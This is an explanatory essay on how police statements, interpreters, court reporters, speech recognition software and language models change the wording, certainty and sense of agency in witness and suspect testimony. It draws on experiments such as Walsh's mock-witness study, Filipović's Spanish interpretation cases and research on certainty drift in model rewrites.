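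These counts weight every detail equally, although some matter far more than others. One witness said "I didn't actually see any damage", and the officer left it out. Like removing a hedge, this removed a limit on what the witness claimed to know. Another witness "couldn't hear what was being said", but the signed statement reads "I recall the conversation during this". A defence lawyer could make strong use of either discrepancy if the recording had been kept.

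Walsh and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with mock witnesses. Thirty people each watched a video, about two and a half minutes long, of a real or simulated crime. Investigators from a small British law enforcement agency then interviewed each witness and wrote a statement. On average, the statements were 87% accurate compared with the interviews, counting omissions as errors, and only one matched its interview completely. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary practice, because the investigators had taken a refresher course the week before and a short video gives a witness less to say than a real crime. Interviewers with better technique wrote more accurate statements, but years of experience made no difference.

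### Typing in front of the suspect

Martha Komter and Tessa van Charldorp have both studied Dutch interrogations, in which the officer types between answers. Officers occasionally read aloud as they type, but Rock points out that even when they type silently, the suspect can tell how interesting an answer was from how long they type, or whether they type at all. A suspect who notices this might well say more about whatever makes the officer type, and the typing would then affect the spoken account as well as the record.

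Milne and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Marijke Malsch and others in which police reports accounted for only 24% of the words spoken in interviews. This figure overstates the loss, because the total includes the officers' words as well as the suspects', and a report can omit much repetition and small talk without losing a claim, but a word count can't show how much of the missing 76% mattered.

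The three countries also write their records in different styles. A Swedish report uses the third person: "When asked about injuries Maria says that it hurts when she breathes." An English witness statement would have "It hurts when I breathe", with no sign of a question. The Dutch hybrid falls between the two, and might have "You ask me about injuries. It hurts when I breathe." (The Dutch version is invented.)

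The English style is the worst of the three for source attribution. The Dutch style shows that the officer brought up the subject, but "I" still suggests that the suspect chose the words. The Swedish style makes it clear that someone else is telling the story, but often leaves the reader unsure where the speaker's claims end and the officer's knowledge begins. A style can only make it easier to show the source. The reports on Jönsson's suspects used the third person and were subject to rules about quotation, but officers still attributed words to the suspects that they had not said.

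Komter, in *Practical narratives in the criminal law process*, follows Dutch statements from the interrogation to the courtroom and concludes that they acquire "a thick layer of legal varnish" on the way. Komter attributes the differences between the spoken and written stories to the circumstances in which officers work and the readers they have in mind, an explanation that does not require bad faith. Prosecutors and judges need to find the elements of an offence in the text, and an officer who has written many reports knows what they look for.

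### How police students read a report

Ask tested whether a report's wording changes what readers conclude, using 30 police trainees at a Swedish university, 26 men and four women, near the end of their training. They read part of a real interview report in which a woman, here called Bridget, said that her husband Tom had punched her. Ask had rewritten it in two versions and gave one to each half of the class. The trainees did not know that there were two. They discussed the text in separate rooms for about half an hour. Ask then brought them together and noted what they thought of Bridget and Tom and how serious they considered the situation.

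The wording of version A invited doubt about Bridget's account. In it, she "claims" that Tom hit her, the assault "is to have taken place", and the phrase "male acquaintance", for the person she had been on the phone to, is in quotation marks. Version B uses "says" or states the punches as fact, and it omits the quotation marks around the phrase.

The trainees who read version A thought the situation was not very serious and partly blamed Bridget. One said, "She hasn't been too beaten up and she had it coming." They repeatedly mentioned the male acquaintance and her visits to the pub, and one drew the quotation marks in the air. The trainees who read version B called it "a serious incident" and did not blame her. They also described Tom as violent and controlling, so version B may have been unfair to him.

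The experiment cannot really show which changes influenced the trainees most, because each version contained all the changes at once. Ask concludes that the quotation marks and the informal vocabulary had the most influence, and that verbs like "claims" had little because the trainees never mentioned them, but a reader can be swayed by a verb without noticing it. Ask also recorded what the groups agreed on rather than what each person thought, so a few confident speakers could have shaped the groups' answers, as Ask partly acknowledges.

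The two versions also make slightly different claims, although Ask writes that the changes left the facts alone. In version A, Tom "sometimes can be" controlling and angry, and he calls her a whore "on occasion". In version B, he is controlling and aggressive, and he calls her a whore habitually. A careful reader ought to find version B more serious. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a set of small edits can reverse a reader's sympathies than that tone alone can. It also used only written text, and Ask made the edits deliberately to push readers in opposite directions.

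Verbs of this kind also appear in real files. Lynn and Canning (2021), in *Additions, Omissions, and Transformations in Institutional ‘Retellings’ of Domestic Violence*, examined 13 forms on which English police officers summarised a case for prosecutors, using statements and interviews that officers had already written up. In one summary, a man "claims that he returned home" to find two people smoking cannabis. Lynn and Canning argue that such wording helped to steer cases towards a caution, a formal warning given instead of a prosecution. However, they selected only cases that ended in a caution, so there are no court cases to compare them with and no way to tell whether the wording made a difference.

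### Reading back and signing

Police officers can reasonably defend many of the differences between an interview and its report. Their job is to produce a relevant and coherent text, and they aren't trained to transcribe. They have to listen, think of the next question and write more or less at the same time, so some loss is inevitable. The Swedish decree allows for this by requiring exact wording only where it matters, such as in a threat. Swedish courts also hear people give their accounts again in person, and Swedish law requires interviewees to check the report, by reading it or hearing the officer read it out, before they approve it.

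The need for a coherent text justifies leaving things out and putting events in order. It hardly justifies hiding that a statement was an answer to a question, because the writer can show this by adding "when asked". It also does not justify adding things the speaker never said. A defence of such additions has to rely on the speaker checking the text, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how well that works.

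In Walsh and colleagues' study, the investigators read their statements back to the mock witnesses, who did not contest the errors, although 29 of the 30 statements had some. Nine interviewers had also summed up the spoken account at the end of the interview and invited changes, but nobody made any. The researchers suggest tiredness, trust in the interviewer or the imbalance of power in a police interview as possible reasons. Most of these witnesses were the investigators' colleagues, so fear of the police is an unlikely reason. But they had nothing at stake, and a real victim might take more care.

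How people check a statement greatly affects how many errors they catch. In an experiment by Christianson and others (2007), people gave an account of a mock crime, and the experimenter made six changes while writing it up. Participants knew they should look for mistakes. Those who read the statement aloud caught 72% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it caught only 15%. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) report these figures in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*. Swedish law treats reading and listening as equivalent, and for someone like Bentley, who could barely read, listening was the only option. The result does not count against Pete's method, because his witnesses heard each phrase while he was still writing it and could respond.

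Sagana and colleagues tested whether people do better with a statement they have written themselves. They showed 101 people, nearly all students, a film of a staged assault and asked them to type an account of it. An experimenter then secretly changed up to four details, such as a bystander's hair colour. The participants later read the altered statement and answered questions about it.

| Time before seeing the altered statement | Changes noticed while reading or answering | Changes noticed in total, including afterwards |
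|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 89% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 37% | 54% |

The last column includes changes that people identified only after the experimenter told them that some statements had been altered, a hint that real witnesses do not get.

Some changes were much easier to miss than others. After a month, most people still noticed the false claim that the attacker had pushed the victim to the ground. Only about one in ten noticed that two friends who had cycled away in the film were described as walking away with their bikes.

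The results for short delays are fairly encouraging and support having witnesses read a statement the same day. But these participants had chosen every word of the original, whereas a witness reading an officer's prose, or an officer reviewing a report drafted by AI, has no wording of their own to compare it with. The month's delay is closer to the delay before a trial, when a witness may reread the statement to prepare. Milne and colleagues warn that errors in the statement can then alter the witness's memory of the event.

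Every change in these experiments was a false detail, which a person can catch by asking whether the sentence is true. Someone who said "I think so" may see nothing wrong with "yes" in the report, particularly if they were fairly sure. Someone who agreed when the interviewer suggested the word "threatening" will find that word correct, even if the report leaves out the question. To notice a lost hedge or a missing question, the speaker would have to remember how the conversation went, and none of these experiments tested that. People would probably do worse at it than at spotting the wrong hair colour.

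Milne and colleagues recommend recording every interview on video. Walsh and colleagues also lean towards recording, but add that an orderly written statement is easier to work with than a recording in which a witness jumps back and forth. Police could keep both, so that a lawyer could check the recording for whether the witness said "I think" or whether the officer raised the subject first. A witness who agrees with the written sentence has little reason to mention either.

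## Accident or act in translated police interviews

A suspect who speaks through an interpreter has even less chance of correcting the record than one who signs a statement written by an officer, because he may not understand the language it is in. The interpreter sometimes has to decide whether to say in English that he did something or that it happened to him.

In *Confession to Make*, Luna Filipović (2021) examined 50 police interviews from the United Kingdom and 50 police interrogations from California, all from closed cases. In one Californian case, a Spanish-speaking man was explaining how the victim, who died, fell on some steps. An officer asked in English, "what did you do with her?" The interpreter turned this into "Y que pasó?" ("And what happened?"). The suspect replied "se me cayó en las gradas", and the interpreter told the officer "I dropped her on the steps". When the officer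 asked where he had dropped her, the interpreter asked "Donde la botaste?", which Filipović translates as "Where did you throw her?" The suspect answered "Aqui" ("Here").

He had said that it was an accident. The Spanish makes this plain through its grammar, and the English does not.

### How grammar marks an accident

A sentence about a dropped glass can name the person involved or leave them out, and it can show whether they dropped it on purpose or leave that open. The usual English constructions differ in whether they name the person, but not in whether they show intent.

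| Construction | Example | Names the person? | Shows whether they meant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | "I dropped the glass" | Yes | No |
| Passive | "The glass was dropped by me" | Yes | No |
| Agentless passive | "The glass was dropped" | No | No |
| Agentless, with the glass as subject | "The glass fell" | No | No |
| Spanish accidental | "Se me cayó el vaso" | Yes | Yes, as unintended |

In the Spanish sentence, "cayó" means "fell" and "me" means "to me", so the speaker is presented as the person the fall happened to. Linguists call this an affective dative. In *Applied Language Typology*, Filipović contrasts "Pedro botó el vaso", where Pedro throws the glass on purpose, with "se le cayó el vaso", where it slips from his hand. Spanish speakers can also describe an accident with an ordinary active verb, but they nearly always add a gesture or a phrase like "sin querer", "without meaning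 to".

According to Filipović (2022), in *From the Crime Scene to the Language Lab and Back*, the full meaning of the suspect's Spanish sentence was that he dropped her by accident. The interpreter's version was not exactly wrong, because "drop" covers both accidents and deliberate acts, and interpreters in legal settings are instructed not to add words that the speaker did not use. That rule is meant to stop them changing testimony, but here it changes the testimony, because English needs two extra words to say what the Spanish already said.

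The suspect may have been lying, since a man who had thrown someone down the stairs might well say "se me cayó". A faithful record would still show that the suspect claimed it was an accident, and the police could then test that claim.

### What the officer heard

Filipović writes that the officer apparently took the translation as a confession to an intentional act, which would make the crime murder rather than manslaughter. No officer or interpreter who questioned the man later seemed to notice that he had denied any intention. The records were anonymous, so she could not find out what happened to him.

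The word "dropped" alone is weak evidence of intention, since people mostly drop things by accident. The way the interpreter translated the questions may have done more damage. The officer asked about something the man did and took "I dropped her" as the answer, but the man had been asked what happened. The interpreter introduced the word "throw", and the man accepted it only by saying where. An officer who knew no Spanish would not have noticed the word, but anyone who later read the bilingual transcript would see the man telling the police where he threw her. If Coulthard is right about "the gun" in Bentley's statement, the damaging assumption there also came from a question.

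The published accounts of this case differ in their wording. In the 2022 article, the suspect says "en las escaleras" where the earlier one has "en las gradas", and the interpreter is a relative of his, translating at the crime scene. In Filipović's (2026) lecture slides, *Language and Culture as Sources of Inequality in US Police Interrogations*, the officer asks "Did you drop her or did she fall?", the suspect answers "Si, se me cayó", and the interpreter reports "Yes, I dropped her". The slides cite the 2021 article for this exchange, but the wording there is different, so it may come from another moment in the case. If the slides' wording is accurate, the error is much worse, because the officer offered a choice between an act and a fall, the suspect chose words closer to the fall, and the interpreter reported the act.

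### Other changes of agency

A clearer mistranslation occurred when a police officer acted as interpreter. A colleague asked whether the suspect had performed a sexual act on another man. The suspect said that the man had wanted it and added "no la puse yo", denying that he had done it himself. The officer translated this as "Yes, because he wanted to", and the questioning moved on.

In another interrogation, an officer asked a suspect in Spanish whether he had pushed a young woman, and he said that he had pushed her hands. The officer repeated the question, the suspect said yes, and the officer told an English-speaking colleague, "Yes, he did." That was accurate, but it left out the suspect's first answer.

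Filipović found 17 confessions or admissions in the 100 files and judged 11 of them inadvertent, meaning that the suspect did not fully realise what he was admitting or that the police inferred more than he had said. The three cases above are among the 11. The files contain real testimony, but police agencies chose which ones to release and she read most of them alone, so we cannot tell from the figures how common such errors are. None of the three suspects seems to have had a professional interpreter. British police are allowed to use only registered and certified interpreters, which should prevent the cruder mistakes.

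Better interpreters would still face sentences with no exact equivalent. In an example from the 2026 slides, a suspect was chopping cheese when an ex-partner "walked into the knife". One Spanish version, "Le clavé el cuchillo accidentalmente", means "I accidentally stuck the knife in him". It keeps the accident but makes the suspect the one who acts. In a second version, the man lunges at the knife and drives it into himself, and in a third he only comes too close, which leaves out the wound. An interpreter therefore has to preserve both who caused the event and whether anyone intended it.

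Translating verbs of movement can also change how an act looks. In a case that Filipović describes, a witness said in Spanish that a man "salió", or went out, by the back door, but the official translation was "ran out". English speakers usually choose verbs that show how someone moves, so the addition may have felt natural to the translator. But running suggests flight, and the witness had not said that the man ran.

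Translation can remove source attribution in the same way. Turkish has one verb form for a speaker who saw Mary miss her flight and another for a speaker who heard about it or worked it out. The plain English translation, "Mary missed her flight", is the same for both. Filipović points out that the distinction matters for judging a witness's reliability.

### Remembering whether it was an accident

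An interviewer can clear up an ambiguous sentence by asking whether the person acted on purpose, but a witness can answer only if they remember. Filipović describes experiments in which Spanish speakers remembered better than English speakers whether events they had seen on video were accidental.

One of her experiments involved 20 English speakers, 20 Spanish speakers and 20 people fluent in both languages. They watched ten short clips of events such as a woman dropping a magazine on purpose or knocking a bottle off a table by mistake, mixed with ten unrelated clips, and described each one. After a two-minute distraction, they had to say whether each event had been accidental or deliberate. A blank answer counted as an error.

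| Group | Error score, deliberate events | Error score, accidental events |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 12.00 | 49.55 |
| Spanish speakers | 15.20 | 12.45 |
| Bilinguals describing in English | 13.75 | 14.20 |
| Bilinguals describing in Spanish | 13.75 | 10.70 |

She labels these scores as percentages in one place and as transformed values in another, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. English speakers did worse only on accidents. The Spanish speakers had used a construction with "se" for every accident they described, while the English speakers rarely said explicitly whether an event was accidental.

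The two groups may have seen the accidents the same way. A Spanish speaker could remember having just said "se le cayó", which marks the fall as accidental, whereas an English speaker who had said "she knocked the bottle off" had no such reminder. Under either explanation, an English-speaking witness who isn't asked at the time whether something was an accident may not be able to say later. However, the groups were small, and the two-minute delay was far shorter than the wait before a trial.

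Filipović has also tested how readers judge mock witness statements, but that experiment varied the degree of certainty, comparing "may have dropped" with "might have dropped". Native English speakers found the two equally reliable, while people who had learned English as a second language trusted "may" more.

### Blame and the choice of verb

The main evidence on whether agentive wording affects blame comes from written English. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the agentive version, a customer called Mrs Smith "flopped her napkin" on a candle, toppled the candle and overturned the table. In the non-agentive version, the napkin flopped, the candle toppled and the table overturned. Neither version said she meant to do it. The students rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of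 the restaurant's $1,500 in costs she should pay.

A second experiment, with 179 students, used the same accounts but added that an independent panel had already rated Mrs Smith's blame as low, medium or high. The wording still affected how much the students thought she should pay. The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Its 589 online participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". Some also watched the video, before or after reading.

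| Experiment | Judgement | Agentive wording | Non-agentive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | Payment | $935 | $689 |
| Fire, with the panel's rating | Payment | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Super Bowl | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

"She toppled the candle" means that she caused it to fall, while "the candle toppled" leaves the cause open, so a reader can reasonably blame her more for the fire after reading the first version. This explanation works less well for people who watched the Super Bowl video, because they could see what Timberlake did. The wording still affected them about as much as it affected people who only read about the incident.

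Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases with "burned it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, against 57% for "it burned". For "broke it" and "it broke", the figures were 76% and 70%. They acknowledge that people may simply have used phrases like "burned it" more often about defendants who were more clearly guilty.

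The experimental result has held up fairly well in English. Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), in the conference poster *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, found that wording affected undergraduates' judgments of both blame and financial liability. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) ran a stricter test in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeating both fire experiments with plans fixed in advance. They confirmed the original findings with a large sample of English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, agentive wording raised blame less and had no effect on the payment in either experiment. The Croatian participants differed from the Americans in more than language, so the reason for the weaker result is unclear.

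Readers will therefore probably blame a speaker somewhat more if the English statement replaces "it fell" with "I dropped it", even if nobody adds "on purpose". The effect in a real case is harder to estimate, because the readers in these experiments had a short text, heard no lawyer argue for the other reading, and were not judging a translated statement.

The person writing the statement may also choose a verb that fits a conclusion they have already reached. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs, and those who used agentive verbs tended to make the person pay more. An officer who already believes a suspect acted deliberately might write "he dropped her" without meaning to slant the record.

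Such patterns also occur outside the laboratory. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, analysed more than 22,000 online accounts of personal conflicts in which other users judged whether the writer was in the wrong. Writers' use of the passive about themselves differed with the verdict. This cannot show that the grammar caused the blame, because people who have behaved badly may describe their behaviour differently.

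### Keeping the original words

Filipović argues that the officer should ask whether an act was intentional, and that interpreters should not decide this for themselves. She recommends training officers and interpreters together and agreeing in advance on how an interpreter can interrupt to explain an ambiguity. One British officer in her files did go back to an apparent confession and ask the suspect what he meant. The man, caught taking alcohol from a supermarket, had said "I have no money, I was going to sell it". His legal representative then explained that the man normally bought goods to resell and that his English was poor.

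A later reader can find a mistranslation like "I dropped her" only if someone has kept the original Spanish. The Californian transcripts gave both languages. The British ones were in English only and sometimes left out as much as 20 minutes of conversation, so Filipović had to go back to the recordings.

Translation software faces the same gap between the languages but may not make the same mistakes. An interpreter works under pressure and follows a rule against adding words, while a developer could instruct a language model to write "by accident" or to flag the ambiguity. The results above all come from human interpreters, human speakers or texts that people wrote, so they don't give an error rate for machine translation of "se me cayó" or show how often a language model tidying an English statement would change "it fell" to "I dropped it". A direct test would use sentences whose meaning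 is clear in the original, preferably from real interviews, and count mistranslations in both directions between accident and deliberate act.

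## Errors by court reporters and speech recognition software

A transcriber who mishears a speaker can change the meaning of a statement before anyone paraphrases it. *Language Bias on Trial*, by the Demystifying Language Project, describes a speaker of Jamaican Creole who explained what he did when he heard gunshots: "mi drop a groun, an den mi staat run." He meant that he dropped to the ground. The transcriber misheard "groun" as "gun" and wrote "I dropped the gun, then I started to run," which implied that the speaker had been holding a gun.

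### Court reporters in Philadelphia

Court reporters write the official record of American trials, and their certifying organisations require them to be 95% or 98% accurate. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested how accurately 27 working reporters, a third of Philadelphia's official pool, transcribed African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech, each with a feature of the dialect's grammar or pronunciation.

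The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence. They had to transcribe it and then paraphrase it in "classroom English", although paraphrasing is not part of their job. Jones and Kalbfeld give the main results in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed entirely correctly | 59.5% |
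| Sentences where an error changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

About 40% of the transcribed sentences contained an error, so roughly three quarters of the faulty ones had an error that changed the facts. (The post also puts the failure rate for paraphrases at 77%, which doesn't fit with 33% and may be a slip for 67%.)

One of the sentences was "he don't be in that neighborhood". In this dialect, an unchanging "be" marks a habit, so the speaker meant that a man is not usually in the neighbourhood. *Black English for Lawyers* (2025) shows lawyers why the grammar matters by contrasting "He be at work", which means that he is usually at work, with "He at work", which means that he is there now. One reporter transcribed the sentence as "We going to be in this neighborhood" and paraphrased it the same way. This dropped the negative and turned a remark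 about someone else's habits into a plan that includes the speaker.

In another sentence, the speaker referred to himself with an expression that contains the N-word and can mean "I" in this dialect. He meant "I got home a long time ago", but a reporter wrote "He got home". Some reporters replaced the word because they were reluctant to write it, and often they had not understood whom it referred to.

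Some reporters transcribed every word correctly but completely misunderstood the meaning, and a few understood the meaning but got words wrong. A lawyer or judge who reads a perfect transcript of this dialect could also misunderstand it.

The study used sentences read aloud without context, each chosen for its dialect features. Real testimony includes many easier sentences, so 31% is not an estimate of how often court records are wrong. In other ways the test was easier than court work, because the reporters heard each sentence twice and said the sound was better than they were used to in court. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones, and experience made no significant difference either.

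Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, tested private transcription services of the kind that American courts and lawyers use. Both the human transcribers and the AI made more mistakes with Black English than with Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that would matter legally.

### Word error rate

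Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's output with a human transcript that they treat as correct, and count the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words), and N the number of words in the human transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

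Suppose a witness says, "You know, I think he had a knife." That is eight words.

| Invented output | Errors | Word error rate | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think he had a knife." | Two deletions | 25% | Almost none |
| "You know, he had a knife." | Two deletions | 25% | A belief becomes a firm claim |
| "You know, I think we had a knife." | One substitution | 12.5% | The speaker joins the man with the knife |

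Word error rate counts every wrong word equally, so omitting a two-word hedge such as "I think" raises it as much as omitting two filler words. The transcript with the most damaging error can therefore get the best score. A low word error rate is still useful because it means fewer words are wrong, but it doesn't show whether the wrong words were the ones that limited what the witness claimed.

Researchers also tidy both texts before comparing them, so that "ten" and "10" count as the same word. The standard program for tidying text from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, also deletes "um" and "uh", so leaving them out does not lower a recogniser's score.

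### What recognisers leave out and make up

Developers train speech recognition software on recordings paired with transcripts. If the transcribers usually left out fillers such as "um", repeated words and false starts, the software will tend to leave them out too. It may also drop words that speakers go on to correct, so that "It was Tuesday, no, Wednesday" becomes "It was Wednesday", and a reader would not know that the witness first said Tuesday. Pauses are usually lost or appear only as gaps between time stamps.

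When sound is unclear, a careful human transcriber can write "inaudible", but a recogniser often produces words that are likely in the context. By 2024 researchers had found that the recogniser Whisper sometimes invented whole sentences, particularly where a recording contained long silences. Recognisers can also repeat a phrase many times, but readers can notice that error more easily than a fluent invented sentence.

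In 2020, researchers tested speech recognition software from five companies and found that error rates were nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The best system had a word error rate of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The software has improved a great deal since then, but Walker's results suggest that the gap has not closed.

### Recognisers on police recordings

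*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska et al., 2025) tested two small versions of Whisper on body-camera recordings from Rochester, New York. Both worked well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes. In a check of 20 recordings, more than a third of the words in each version's transcripts were missing from the other's. The check did not use human transcripts, so it cannot show which version was right.

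The recordings captured officers' speech better than civilians' because the officer wears the camera and is closest to its microphone. The software that separated the voices also sometimes confused the speakers. This error is serious because an officer's suggestion could be attributed to the civilian.

Larger speech recognition models still make many errors on police radio. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tested a large version of Whisper and a newer model, Qwen3-ASR, on radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago. Before any extra training, the models' word error rates ranged from 34% to 44%. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, tested the same two models on Baltimore recordings and found error rates of 60% and 68%. An older version of Whisper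 had a lower rate of 48%.

Much of this difference probably comes from the scoring. Molloy and colleagues calculated an error rate for each recording and averaged the rates, so one wrong word in a one-word message counts as much as a long message that is wrong throughout. Chaparala and colleagues also converted the spoken numbers in radio codes to a standard form before scoring. A buyer comparing the advertised error rates of two products could easily mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in accuracy.

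Chaparala and colleagues also tried to pick out the bad transcripts automatically. Filtering by the recogniser's own confidence removed less than two hours from about 24 hours of recordings, even though the transcripts were full of errors. They did better with an LLM judge, a language model that they asked whether each transcript was plausible as police radio. They then retrained the recogniser on the transcripts that passed, and repeated the process. With each round the judge accepted more transcripts, but the accepted ones contained more errors. They suspect that the transcripts were becoming more plausible without becoming more accurate. A busy officer who skims a transcript for anything odd would probably miss the same errors.

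The errors were also systematic. Molloy and colleagues found that Whisper often missed "10", "4" and "9", which are parts of police codes such as "10-4", and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. Using software alone, they could reliably estimate how often 43% of police keywords occurred. Having people transcribe a sample partly corrected for the errors and raised this to 56%. The method is useful for research on policing because it corrects totals across thousands of recordings, but it cannot correct the record of one person's answer.

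Police radio is noisy, clipped and full of jargon, so a recogniser should do much better in a quiet interview room. Both radio studies examined police vocabulary but not hedges. People often say "I think" quickly and quietly, so a recogniser may miss it more often than a word like "knife". To test this, someone would have to count the hedges in recorded interviews and check how many appear in the transcripts.

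### Reading an interview and hearing it

A transcript with every word right can still give a different impression from the recording. The murder suspect's interview described earlier, which made a worse impression on readers than on listeners, comes from the first experiment in Aston University's "For the Record" project. Deamer, Richardson and colleagues (2022) give the full results in another article called *For the Record*. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the suspect was credible or guilty. Readers were less likely to believe the account, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), and with 23 questions in the survey, about one such result could be expected by chance. The evidence for a difference in how defensive the suspect seemed was much stronger (p = 0.001).

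The participants' comments help explain the difference. Listeners described the suspect's emotion as genuine 22 times, and readers only twice. The transcript noted crying and sniffing, but one reader wrote "I'm told she's emotional", and others said they could not judge without hearing the tone of voice.

Fillers can also affect how certain a speaker seems. Deamer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to take "um" and "er" as signs of uncertainty when reading them than when hearing them. Keeping every "um" in a transcript can therefore make a speaker seem less sure than they do on the recording, and leaving out "I think" makes them seem more sure.

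A natural remedy would be for transcripts to show more of how people spoke. Tompkinson and Haworth (2024) tested this in *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts*, using 300 people and two clips from a mock police interview. For each clip, 150 people either heard the recording, read a plain transcript, or read a detailed one that marked pauses, emphasis, laughter, whispering and overlapping speech.

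For the first clip, readers of the plain transcript broadly agreed with listeners on nine traits, including how anxious, sincere and credible the man seemed, while readers of the detailed transcript judged him more harshly. For the second clip, readers of the plain transcript found him more aggressive, agitated, defensive and angry than listeners did, and the detailed transcript removed this difference.

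The pauses may explain this. Marking a short pause in a transcript draws attention to something that a listener would ignore. None of the interviewee's pauses in the first clip lasted more than two seconds, and listeners mentioned pauses only seven times when explaining their judgements, compared with 39 times for readers of the detailed transcript. The second clip had pauses of 2.9, 5.8 and 7.9 seconds, and both groups mentioned them about equally often (34 and 37 times).

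This is somewhat reassuring about speech recognition software, because leaving out short pauses may bring readers' impressions closer to those of listeners. The reassurance doesn't extend to an eight-second silence before an answer, which software that drops all pauses will also leave out. Two seconds is a reasonable guess at the cutoff between pauses that can be left out and those that should be kept, but it is only a guess, because both clips came from one man in a mock interview.

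### Hearing what the transcript suggests

When a recording is poor, a transcript can change what people hear in it, so going back to the recording may not reveal the transcript's errors. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, used one minute of a covert recording from an Australian murder trial. Australian law lets police provide a transcript to help the jury with such recordings. The police transcript in this case included the words "at the start we made a pact", which played a crucial part in the conviction. Later research found that the police had misheard them.

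Fraser first asked 76 people to listen without a transcript and write down what they heard. Almost all of them heard the word "money" at one point, but they agreed on little else. Fraser then asked half of them to listen for the "pact" phrase and the other half to listen for "Adelaide bank account", a phrase made up for the experiment.

| Phrase | Wrote it before anyone suggested it | Afterwards heard it, or thought they did, in the expected place |
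|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 |

The invented phrase fitted the sounds fairly well, and another 19 people had already written "bank account" without "Adelaide". The police phrase fitted badly, which is probably why fewer people accepted it. But more than a quarter of those given it heard words that none of the 76 had heard unprompted. Suggestions also affected what people heard in other parts of the recording. Among people who had been listening for the bank account phrase, 37% wrote "bank" in a different passage, compared with 3% before the suggestion.

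Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, used a 1994 emergency call from New Zealand in which David Bain reported finding his family murdered. A court later convicted him of killing them. More than a decade afterwards, while police were preparing for a retrial, an officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the call. Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that he was wrong. The jury at the retrial never heard the passage, and acquitted Bain.

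None of the 50 students in the experiment heard "I shot the prick" in Bain's call at first, and 19 heard no words at all. Once the researchers suggested the phrase, about half accepted that Bain might have said it. Hearing a rival suggestion first did not prevent this. In the group that first received "I can't breathe", 84% accepted it, and about half of the group then accepted "I shot the prick" minutes later. Courts sometimes give a jury two competing transcripts, and this result is a reason to doubt that jurors can choose between them by listening. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011) reported an earlier experiment with the same call and 190 participants. Many who accepted the phrase went on hearing it after they learned of evidence against it, and the phrase affected whether they thought Bain was guilty.

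Cleaning up the sound may not help either. The University of Melbourne's *Research Report* describes Fraser's test of a recording that a documentary had supposedly enhanced to reveal four incriminating phrases. Listeners without a transcript heard none of the phrases in either the original or the enhanced version, but some heard the exact phrases once Fraser suggested them.

These recordings were real, but none was a police interview, and all were far less clear than interview recordings normally are. Listeners are much less open to suggestion when speech is clear. But recognisers often invent text where the speech is unclear, so an officer who checks a draft by reading along with the recording is in much the same position as Fraser's listeners, and may sincerely believe they hear the invented words. It would be safer for the officer to listen to a doubtful passage and write down what they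 can hear before looking at the software's draft.

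## How language models change the certainty of a claim

A language model that rewrites an interview transcript can remove the speaker's hedges, even if speech recognition got every word right. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change the certainty of sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one series of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present", although the model received no new information about the patient.

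These sources are written text, not testimony. Scientists and radiologists follow professional conventions about when to write "may" or "suggests", but a witness answering an officer's questions does not. The rates below are therefore not estimates for witness statements, although researchers could apply the same measure to such statements.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is then:

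δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less sure. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ ≠ 0. It is the sum of the upward rate (δ > 0) and the downward rate (δ < 0). If a model makes 30 of 100 sentences sound surer and 20 less sure, its distortion rate is 50%, and it raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

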